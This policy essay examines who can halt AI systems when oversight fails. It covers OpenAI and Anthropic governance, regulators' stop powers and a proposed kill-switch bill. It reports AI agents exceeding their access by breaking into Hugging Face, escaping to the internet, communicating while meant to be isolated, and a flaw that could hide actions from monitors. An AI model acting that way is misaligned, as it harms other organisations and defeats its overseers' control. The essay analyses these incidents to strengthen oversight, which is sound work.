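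Deciding when the first nurse can return is harder. If she was exhausted, she can come back after a proper rest. But she may also have approved proposals within seconds because she had come to trust the system too much, which sleep won't change. The patient-safety lead could let her work her next shift alongside another overseer and plant some errors in her cases. If she catches too few of them, she needs training. If her colleagues on the night shift do no better, the hospital has misidentified the cause and should keep the system off at night until it finds the right one.

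## When an AI developer cannot oversee its own systems

The hospital's patient-safety lead is independent enough to keep the system off at night, but an AI developer running an unreleased model on its own computers may have nobody that independent. The developer built the model, chooses its overseers, keeps the logs and decides whether the run continues, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

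AI developers leave much of their oversight to automated monitors, because people can't keep up. These monitors read what agents write and do, and alert a person when something looks wrong. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. At about 350 actions an hour and a minute to check each one, six people would have had to work without a break to keep up. A developer is unfit to oversee its agents if its monitors are off or if nobody acts on the alerts.

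### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI made its business a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to this structure in return for commitments, mostly about who controls the company and its safety decisions.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board reviews how OpenAI handles safety when it develops and deploys models. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also promised the committee a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. When the corporation's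 directors decide such matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same terms. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive whatever the board learns about safety.

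Managers make decisions before the board committee does. OpenAI (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several parts of the company, that assesses risks and safeguards and advises the leadership. The board committee can then delay a major release until OpenAI has resolved the committee's concerns.

The committee looks hard to overrule. The nonprofit's board could reduce the committee's authority, but it would have to notify California's attorney general first, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about the agreement. The arrangement's weakness is that nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only one who did not, and OpenAI had until late October to add a second.

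Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said that the committee had formally requested two delays, had caused others by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. So the committee does use its authority, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which models it delayed or why, and requests that the company accepted don't show what would happen if the company refused one.

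It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. Its right to approve actions on safety and security could cover both, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which actions it covers. The committee consists of part-time directors and had no known staff of its own in September, so even with a clear right to stop a test, it would depend on managers to tell it the test was going wrong.

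The memorandum's wording allows the committee to act on weak oversight. The committee can halt a release even if the model is below the risk thresholds, so it could refuse one because nobody is monitoring the model properly, without finding that the model is dangerously capable.

OpenAI's main policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a narrower trigger. It requires OpenAI to stop developing a model further once OpenAI judges that the model has reached "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. The framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, weaker document to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, which mostly covers models released to others. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it violates this second document. If the campaigners have read both documents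 correctly, the state is least able to enforce OpenAI's promises about internal use.

### Who can stop a model at Anthropic

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately and whether to keep developing or deploying it. They then report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

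The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring their approval in this case is sensible, because a company under commercial pressure will find the argument attractive. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. It would be safer to treat an objection from either as a refusal.

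According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of the policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

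Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if even one rival is close behind with poor safeguards.

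Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others go on, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research. This is a serious argument against stopping development for months, but a much weaker one for continuing a single test while the monitors are broken, because the company can resume that test in days. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but nobody is required to order a pause.

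Weak oversight matters under the policy mainly because Anthropic may have to disclose it, perhaps months later. A lapse in monitoring doesn't in itself oblige the company to halt the model. Anthropic describes its monitoring in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and must either keep to that description or report noteworthy departures from it. If it concludes that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

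| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides | The leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them | The Safety and Security Committee | The board and the trust, if the case depends heavily on marginal risk |
| What requires a delay or halt | Critical capability | A highly capable model, in two competitive situations |
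| Is weak oversight a ground? | The committee may act on it but doesn't have to | The company may act on it but doesn't have to |
| Outside enforcement | Agreements with two attorneys general | None under the policy, which is voluntary |

These commitments are mostly about whether to develop or release a model. Anthropic's policy mentions pausing deployment, which could include a model already in use. But neither that policy nor OpenAI's agreement with California explains how to halt a running model. An employee on night duty would need to know whether she may act alone, which of the model's permissions to cancel first and which records to keep. Perez found a similar gap in a survey of 40 laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate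 the stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

### The attack that OpenAI did not notice

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August, the same day as an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety. Not For Private Gain uses both, along with press reports and a conference talk by OpenAI staff, to reconstruct what the company knew beforehand.

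About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages by 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack began the following weekend.

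Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. (Perez gives four days, probably counting from Hugging Face's announcement.) OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

Staff at OpenAI evidently had the power to stop the evaluation, since they resumed it after the server crash, but they had no rule for when to use that power. Like the staff at La Porte interpreting their alarms, the June responders had to decide whether odd behaviour was serious, and they chose the less disruptive answer. One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so the June activity may not have looked unusual.

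A rule about oversight would have been easier to follow than one that depended on predicting the attack. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but the company acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". If OpenAI had required a working monitor before starting any such evaluation, this one couldn't have begun without one.

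A rule based on dangerous capability is a poor substitute here, because OpenAI was running the evaluation partly to find out how capable the models were. Such a rule can't protect anyone during the test that determines whether it applies. The developer has to assume before the test that the model may be dangerous, and oversee it accordingly.

The public record doesn't show whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the events of May and June. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. A committee that learns of a problem only after an attack can delay the next release, but it can't do much about an experiment already under way.

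Anthropic and Meta models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after the companies accidentally ran them without proper isolation. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as arguably the most serious because of its scale, sophistication and effects.

### What OpenAI paused, and why it restarted

OpenAI stopped more readily after July. When Astra, its next major model, approached critical capability in cybersecurity, the company paused some of its training and evaluation. On 18 August it announced new safeguards, promised to update the Preparedness Framework, and said it would slow its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

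The framework should already have contained the conditions for that restart. OpenAI had said it would add safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level, but it hadn't updated the document since April 2025. It therefore had to devise the safeguards and judge whether they were good enough at the same time. The safeguards included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and more monitoring. These sound reasonable, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with, so it is hard to tell whether the company chose its conditions because it could meet them.

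In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

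OpenAI's test of whether its containment held was a better basis for restarting than a list of new precautions. The railway at Nantes needed to test its hand brakes in the same way. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites depend on, so a developer's containment can fail because of software the developer didn't write. The test was limited to flaws the agents could find, and a more capable model may find others.

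OpenAI also judged the results itself. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed, so the announcement gave outsiders no chance to object beforehand.

| What happened | Who noticed | What stopped | What allowed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents crashed a server, 4 July | OpenAI | Cyber evaluations, for about three days | A patched server |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | The intrusion, which Hugging Face stopped itself | Hugging Face had no reason to restart it |
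| Astra neared critical capability, August | OpenAI | Some training and evaluation, with the largest run restarting on 28 August | New safeguards that OpenAI chose |
| A research model reached the internet, September | OpenAI | Training of the most capable models, until 1 October | Escape tests and repairs that OpenAI judged |

OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Straits Times doesn't report how serious these cases were or how many of the organisations already knew. Still, OpenAI probably missed most of the cases as they happened, since it found so many in a review. That is stronger evidence about its fitness as an overseer than the one major attack, because any organisation can fail once.

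### Do embedded evaluators hold a veto?

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could tell a board or the public that a company's monitors weren't working, but they could stop a run only if the company gave them that power.

OpenAI had already tried a small version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. The two researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

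In three weeks, two outside evaluators found several weaknesses that OpenAI had overlooked, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Their findings are a good argument for outside evaluation, though they might have found less with less access.

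The terms were much less favourable to the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. They published the summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. The reported terms gave the evaluators no power to halt anything. If they had discovered that nobody was monitoring a dangerous experiment, they would have had to persuade OpenAI to stop it.

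On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because they don't have the same access as employees. He hopes OpenAI will build on this first phase with a stronger arrangement.

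Anthropic's policy on external review doesn't include a veto either. The company must commission a review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request one. Anthropic may not choose reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. The reviewers get the report within a week after the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have made their decision.

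A full veto would make evaluators responsible for decisions they may not understand well enough, and would give companies a strong reason to choose timid evaluators. A short hold would be easier to defend. For example, evaluators could be allowed to suspend an internal run for three days on narrow grounds, such as a broken monitor or agents that have escaped their isolation. Four holds in a year would delay a project by 12 days, or about 3 per cent of the year. The company could resume the run after three days, but its board would have to sign a statement explaining the decision to resume.

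### The White House accord

OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil commitments it made under the White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

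An accord of this kind would have changed little at OpenAI in July. The company already had a board committee that could halt releases, but the committee doesn't appear to have known what the agents were doing. An auditor might have found that the monitors weren't covering the evaluation, but only if the audit had covered internal experiments before the attack. The accord would be more useful if each company published what its auditor examined and how quickly the auditor must report an unmonitored system to the board.

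Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI cited the accord in November without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. The omission may mean nothing, but a company that has made two promises can be tempted to judge itself by the weaker one. Not For Private Gain makes the same complaint about OpenAI's two safety frameworks.

### Letting employees stop a run

AI developers could give their technical staff the authority to stop internal tests and training runs, similar to the stop-work authority that offshore oil workers have. If staff can save the work and restart it, a needless halt to an internal experiment only wastes some computing time and annoys colleagues.

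Employees at Anthropic can already report suspected breaches of its policy, including anonymously. The company promises to investigate promptly and to protect them from retaliation. They have a choice of recipients, and if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports and could notice a false statement in them. But the model can keep running while the company investigates a reported breach.

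Many employees of leading AI companies are worried. Perez notes that more than 1,200 of them signed a statement in July calling for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI research. But signing a statement with many others is easier than halting a colleague's experiment.

Authority alone wouldn't have helped the OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May, because it didn't realise that they mattered. The company would also have had to write down a few events that always require a halt. For example:

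- agents that should be isolated are communicating
- a required monitor is off or has stopped recording
- an agent has used a password or permission that nobody gave it
- nobody can explain an agent's activity within an hour

The first of these would have applied two months before the attack. The last would cause the most needless halts, since research systems do many puzzling things. A developer might reasonably allow more time for agents with no access to anything valuable. As in other organisations, a manager outside the team should decide when the run may resume.

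### Should developers keep the decision?

The case for leaving the decision with developers is mainly that they know their systems best and can act fastest. OpenAI's engineers know how its systems fit together and can cut off a model's access in moments, while METR and Redwood needed permission and an escort to look at the code. Outsiders may also halt the wrong thing, or halt far more than necessary, as Anthropic thought the US government did when it ordered restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Companies also worry that evaluators who work inside several of them will carry secrets to rivals.

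The events of 2026 weaken the first part of that case. OpenAI was in the best position to know what its agents were doing, but Hugging Face found out first. Being able to act fast is also of little use if nobody recognises the reason to act. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation within minutes on 27 June, but they advised against stopping it.

In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues against self-regulation because the companies that decide whether AI products are safe are also racing to sell them and satisfy investors. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks, she writes, it may have acted responsibly, but the public was still relying on the discretion of a few executives. She would prefer a network of independent research institutes, with their own computers and stable funding, that would test systems before and after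 release and publish the results.

Such institutes would be hard to staff. By her figures, nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, and private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Even METR receives access and computing credits from companies whose models it tests. The federal government's testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and concentrates on national security.

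Hatheway compares AI with medicines, which companies must test under rules set by the US Food and Drug Administration. But drug companies run their own trials and the regulator judges the results, so the comparison supports a less drastic change than taking safety work away from developers. It also fits the release of models better than their internal use, because a new drug can't harm the public while it is still in the laboratory. OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, so an institute that examined models shortly before release would have been too late to prevent the attack.

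OpenAI's directors may also have conflicts of interest. In July 2026 the company appointed two directors to both of its boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Customers may want a safe product as much as anyone, and all of OpenAI's directors are legally bound to put the mission first on questions of safety. But they may find it hard to judge how long to delay a release when almost everyone they hear from works for OpenAI or buys from it.

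Knowledge and speed matter most for halting a system, so more of the developer's own staff should be able to do it than at present. But after a serious failure of oversight, the developer should have to meet the same restart condition as other organisations and show an outside reviewer that its monitors work. After OpenAI's pause in September, METR and Redwood could have checked the repairs before 1 October, since they had finished their pilot in August and already knew the monitoring system. The check would probably have delayed OpenAI by a few more days.

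## What public authorities may order

METR and Redwood could examine OpenAI's monitoring system only because OpenAI invited them. A public authority with the right legal power doesn't need an invitation, and the company must obey its orders. Regulators of nuclear plants, mines and ships have long been able to stop work when the people doing it are unfit, even if the equipment hasn't failed. Governments have begun to stop AI systems too, but legislators wrote most of the available powers for defective products, harm that has already happened or threats to national security.

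### The nuclear plant whose operators slept

On 24 March 1987 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, received a report that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the company that ran the plant, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down the one working reactor within 36 hours. The other was already off for refuelling and had to stay off.

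The NRC initially found, in *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987), that control room staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. It also found that their supervisors and the plant's senior managers had either condoned this or should have known about it. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, adds that operators had played video games and at times left the control room area unattended. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that on at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once.

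The NRC issued the order because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant in a way that protected the public. The order didn't depend on an accident or a fault in the reactors. Under that standard, a regulator has to explain why it has lost confidence, but it doesn't have to prove that an accident is likely. The company then has to restore that confidence. According to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the order took effect as soon as the NRC issued it, so the company could contest it only after shutting down. The NRC relied on the first results of an investigation, and its staff didn't receive the full report until December.

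A week is fast, but the NRC had earlier warnings. One of its own inspectors had seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, nearly 22 months before the order. In June 1986 the agency criticised the operators' complacency and proposed a fine for their mistakes. A regulator that hears about a problem days or months later can't protect anyone from one drowsy operator, but it can recognise a pattern that managers have tolerated, which the NRC was slow to do.

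### Two years to restart

The NRC had to approve a detailed plan for running the plant safely before Philadelphia Electric could ask to restart either reactor. The company submitted its first plan in August 1987. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) records that the agency's staff stopped reviewing this first plan in October. The plan didn't address the company's failure to find its own problems, and it didn't connect the causes it listed to the remedies it proposed.

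The revised plan, which the staff accepted in October 1988, traced nine problems named in the shutdown order to four causes. The plant's managers had led it poorly. The company had been late in training replacement operators. The plant's culture dated from before the accident at Three Mile Island and came in large part from coal and oil plants. Senior executives had failed to see how serious the problems were becoming. By then the company's chairman and president had both retired.

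The NRC considered revoking the operators' licences but decided against it after meeting each of them following their retraining. The retraining appeared to have worked, the operators had admitted their part in the problem, and the agency thought their experience was worth keeping. It also held that management was largely responsible. The shift superintendents, who had supervised the operators, did lose their licences, because the company had already taken them off licensed duties.

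The NRC proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, its first against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The fine the NRC proposed for the company was the largest in the agency's history.

The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart. A fourth commissioner abstained because he had once sat on the company's board. Before the plant could reach full power, the company still had to complete several months of technical checks while inspectors watched. The company had replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. Of the 39 control room operators then at the plant, 24 had worked there at the time of the shutdown.

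The NRC evidently thought the organisation needed to change more than the people at the controls did. That seems reasonable, since a night shift is unlikely to sleep for months unless its supervisors let it. But improvements that depend on particular managers can be short-lived. According to a memo filed with Stello's paper, Commissioner James Curtiss visited about a month before the vote. He was concerned that four of the six new shift managers were due to move to other jobs within six to ten months, barely enough time to get both reactors running. A restart order for an AI system could deal with this by requiring the deployer to keep key overseers in post for a set period, or to repeat its tests when they leave.

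The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement electricity and its share of the fine. A regulator will hesitate to use a power that expensive, and the NRC didn't use it when security guards at the same plant fell asleep years later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* notes that the NRC neither shut a reactor nor fined anyone, and issued only a mild formal finding in 2008. Guards don't control a reactor, and the advocacy group points out that in 1987 sleeping on duty had been a deliberate practice that management knew about. Both are fair reasons to treat the cases differently, but the different outcomes also show how much "reasonable assurance" leaves to the regulator's judgment.

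### Removing a miner or holding a ship

US mining law allows a much smaller intervention. Under the U.S. Code, a federal inspector who finds a miner without the required safety training must declare him "a hazard to himself and to others" and order him out of the mine. He may not return until an inspector determines that he has received the training. The U.S. Code's *Mandatory health and safety training* requires at least 40 hours for a new underground miner with no experience.

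The employer must keep paying an untrained miner during his training and may not punish him, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 30, §814*, a plain-language summary of the statute. The cost therefore falls on the company that failed to train him, and he has no reason to hide his lack of training from an inspector. An authority that inspects AI deployers could have the same power over overseers. If it found an untrained nurse overseeing a triage system, it would send her for training on full pay, and the hospital would have to find a replacement or halt the system. Whether an overseer has been trained is easy to check, and the inspector has no discretion to abuse. But training is only indirect evidence that an overseer can do the job.

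For ships, authorities can act on the crew's tiredness as well as its training. Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/16/EC* (2009), a port authority must detain a ship, or stop the operation concerned, if an inspection finds deficiencies clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment. *Article 24 Detention*, an EU provision reproduced on the UK's legislation website, lists grounds for detention that include having too few crew and being unable to staff the first watch of a voyage, and the watches after it, with people who are "sufficiently rested and otherwise fit for duty".

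The European Union's *Directive 1999/95* (1999) lets an authority keep a ship in port until its crew has rested, based on either records of working hours or an inspector's reasonable belief that the crew are excessively fatigued. A reasonable belief is weak evidence for punishing someone, but it seems enough here because the inspector is only delaying a voyage, and the delay may end once the crew has slept.

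Under guidelines reproduced in RISK4SEA's *PSC Guidelines for Ships' Detention*, inspectors should consider a ship's intended voyage and let it sail with some deficiencies, rather than detain it, if this creates no unreasonable danger. In the United States, a detained ship's owner can appeal, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *List of Ships Detained*.

Inspectors may also find understaffing alongside so many other faults that nobody can tell how much the understaffing contributed to the ship's detention. The Hong Kong Marine Department's *Ships Detained in Hong Kong Due to PSC Inspection in July 2025* (2025) lists a ship with three people on board, at least six fewer than it needed. Its main engine and generators also didn't work.

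Detaining a ship in port is less risky than halting a system in use, because the ship is already in a safe state. An authority could create similar checkpoints for AI systems. For example, it might assess whether the people overseeing a hospital's triage system are fit to do so before the hospital extends the system to a second department, where nobody relies on it yet.

### California's suspension of Cruise

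In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver.

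The Cruise taxi had no driver, so the DMV was judging the company. It considered the cars unsafe for public roads and also said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise at first showed it video that left out the dragging, which Cruise denied. Whoever was right, misrepresentation is an important ground for AI because an authority with few inspectors must rely on what a company tells it. If the company's reports are misleading, the authority can't know whether anything else the company says about its oversight is true.

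The suspension had no end date, but the DMV told Cruise what it had to do before it could apply to have the permits restored. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect made it put human overseers back in the cars. This was narrower than banning the cars altogether, although the Tempe crash shows that having someone in the driver's seat isn't enough.

| Who was or may be found unfit | What the authority needs | What it stops | What allows the return |
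|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom's operators and managers | A loss of "reasonable assurance" | The whole plant | An approved plan, retraining, inspections and a vote |
| An untrained miner | Missing training | That miner's work | Training confirmed by an inspector |
| A ship's crew | Too few qualified people, or a reasonable belief that they are exhausted | The voyage | Enough crew, or enough rest |
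| Cruise | Unsafe cars and misleading safety information | Driverless operation | Steps set by the DMV |

### What AI law provides

AI law contains few comparable powers. Only seven of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding stop requirement. In the United States, Congress has not created a general power to stop AI systems. Perez reads the state AI laws as imposing duties to report, assess and disclose without giving anyone the power to interrupt a system.

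The EU has the most developed powers. Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let national authorities act against AI systems. Article 93 lets the European Commission act against developers of general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and agents. South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for emergency shutdown, and Vietnam's AI law, passed in 2025, provides for suspension. None of these provisions lists an unfit overseer as a ground for intervention, so the last column below is an interpretation.

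| Power | What triggers it | Is unfit oversight enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 79: correct, withdraw or recall a system | The system presents a risk and breaches the Act | Possibly, if overseers lack the training or authority that the Act requires |
| EU Article 80: reclassify a system | The developer wrongly treated it as not high-risk | No |
| EU Article 82: remove a remaining risk | A high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous | Possibly, for example if trained overseers are exhausted |
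| EU Article 83: correct formal faults | Missing markings, registration or documents | No |
| EU Article 93(1)(c): restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Possibly, but only for a model on the market |
| South Korea: emergency shutdown | Urgent danger to life or health | Only if the danger is already urgent |
| Vietnam: suspension or recall | Mainly a serious incident | Probably not before any harm |

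The strongest case under EU law for acting against unfit oversight combines Articles 26 and 79 of the AI Act. A hospital that assigns untrained staff to oversee a triage system breaches its Article 26 duty to assign competent overseers. An authority could then argue under Article 79 that the system, as the hospital uses it, puts patients at risk, and require the hospital to correct this. The hospital would reply that Article 79 is about whether the system complies with the Act, and that nothing is wrong with the system. The wording allows both arguments.

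The procedure is also slow. The authority first evaluates the system, then gives the company up to 15 working days to fix the problem. It can set a shorter deadline, but it normally restricts the system only if the company doesn't act in time. Three weeks is acceptable for hiring more overseers, but far too long if nobody is watching a system that could injure someone the same day.

Under Article 81, other countries' authorities can object to a national measure, and the Commission then decides whether it was justified, within six months of being notified of the measure. This gives companies some protection against one country's mistakes, but a wrongly halted system could stay off in that country for half a year. Most of the duties an authority would enforce against a hospital or an employer don't apply until December 2027.

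Article 93(1)(c) has the broadest trigger, since it sets no threshold of harm. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with its request. But the article's three remedies, which are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, are written for models that the developer has put on the market. They are poorly suited to unreleased models running on their developer's own computers, like the models that attacked Hugging Face.

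Perez cites an older EU law that comes closer to what is missing. The Seveso III directive on major industrial accidents requires authorities to prohibit the use of a plant whose safety measures are "seriously deficient". The authority doesn't have to wait for an explosion or find a faulty valve. A similar clause for AI could require an authority to halt a dangerous system if the arrangements for overseeing it are seriously deficient.

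### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has no power designed for AI, so it has used its power over exports. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It offered the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or provide infrastructure. In Fable 5, separate software sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

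Three days later, as Perez recounts, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards, but disclosed no specific finding about national security. It hasn't published the directive or stated which law it relied on. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

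Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and the government let the models return in stages. It loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez thinks existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return. The condition for the return was sensible because it addressed the specific weakness behind the order, but Anthropic could have planned for it more easily if the condition had been known in advance.

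The government did not cite unfit oversight as a reason for the halt. If it had learned that nobody at Anthropic was monitoring the models, export controls would have been a strange remedy, since an unmonitored model is no safer when an American uses it. The breadth of the halt came as much from the legal tool as from the danger. With a power to order Anthropic to disable certain abilities until it fixed the filter, the government could have left most users with a working product.

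President Trump had signed Executive Order 14,409 on frontier AI about a week earlier, but Perez notes that it doesn't identify anyone who may order a company to halt a deployment. The order also creates no procedure for taking a model out of use. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing new models, so a developer doesn't need the government's permission to build a frontier model. The order's main enforcement tool is criminal law, and it tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

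In the same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. It complied under protest, and the agreements it acted under were voluntary. A company that was less cooperative or faced closer competition could leave them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9917, would create a proper legal power. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the official House record. The details below come from the sponsor's text of 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

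The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from producing output, cut off users and shut it down entirely.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four:

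- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the developer or operator loses control of a system that is pursuing a goal nobody intended

The bill does not list unfit oversight as a ground for an order. If every monitor at a developer failed but the model behaved well, the Secretary would have no ground to act. The government would have to wait until something went wrong, whereas the NRC could shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant before anything did.

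The bill might not even cover the kind of event that inspired it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill. But the definition excludes what happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached another company's computers. It is harder to get around the requirement that a company offer the technology to others and earn money from it, which an unreleased model doesn't obviously meet. The Secretary could change the definitions by rule, but a better bill would include internal models from the start.

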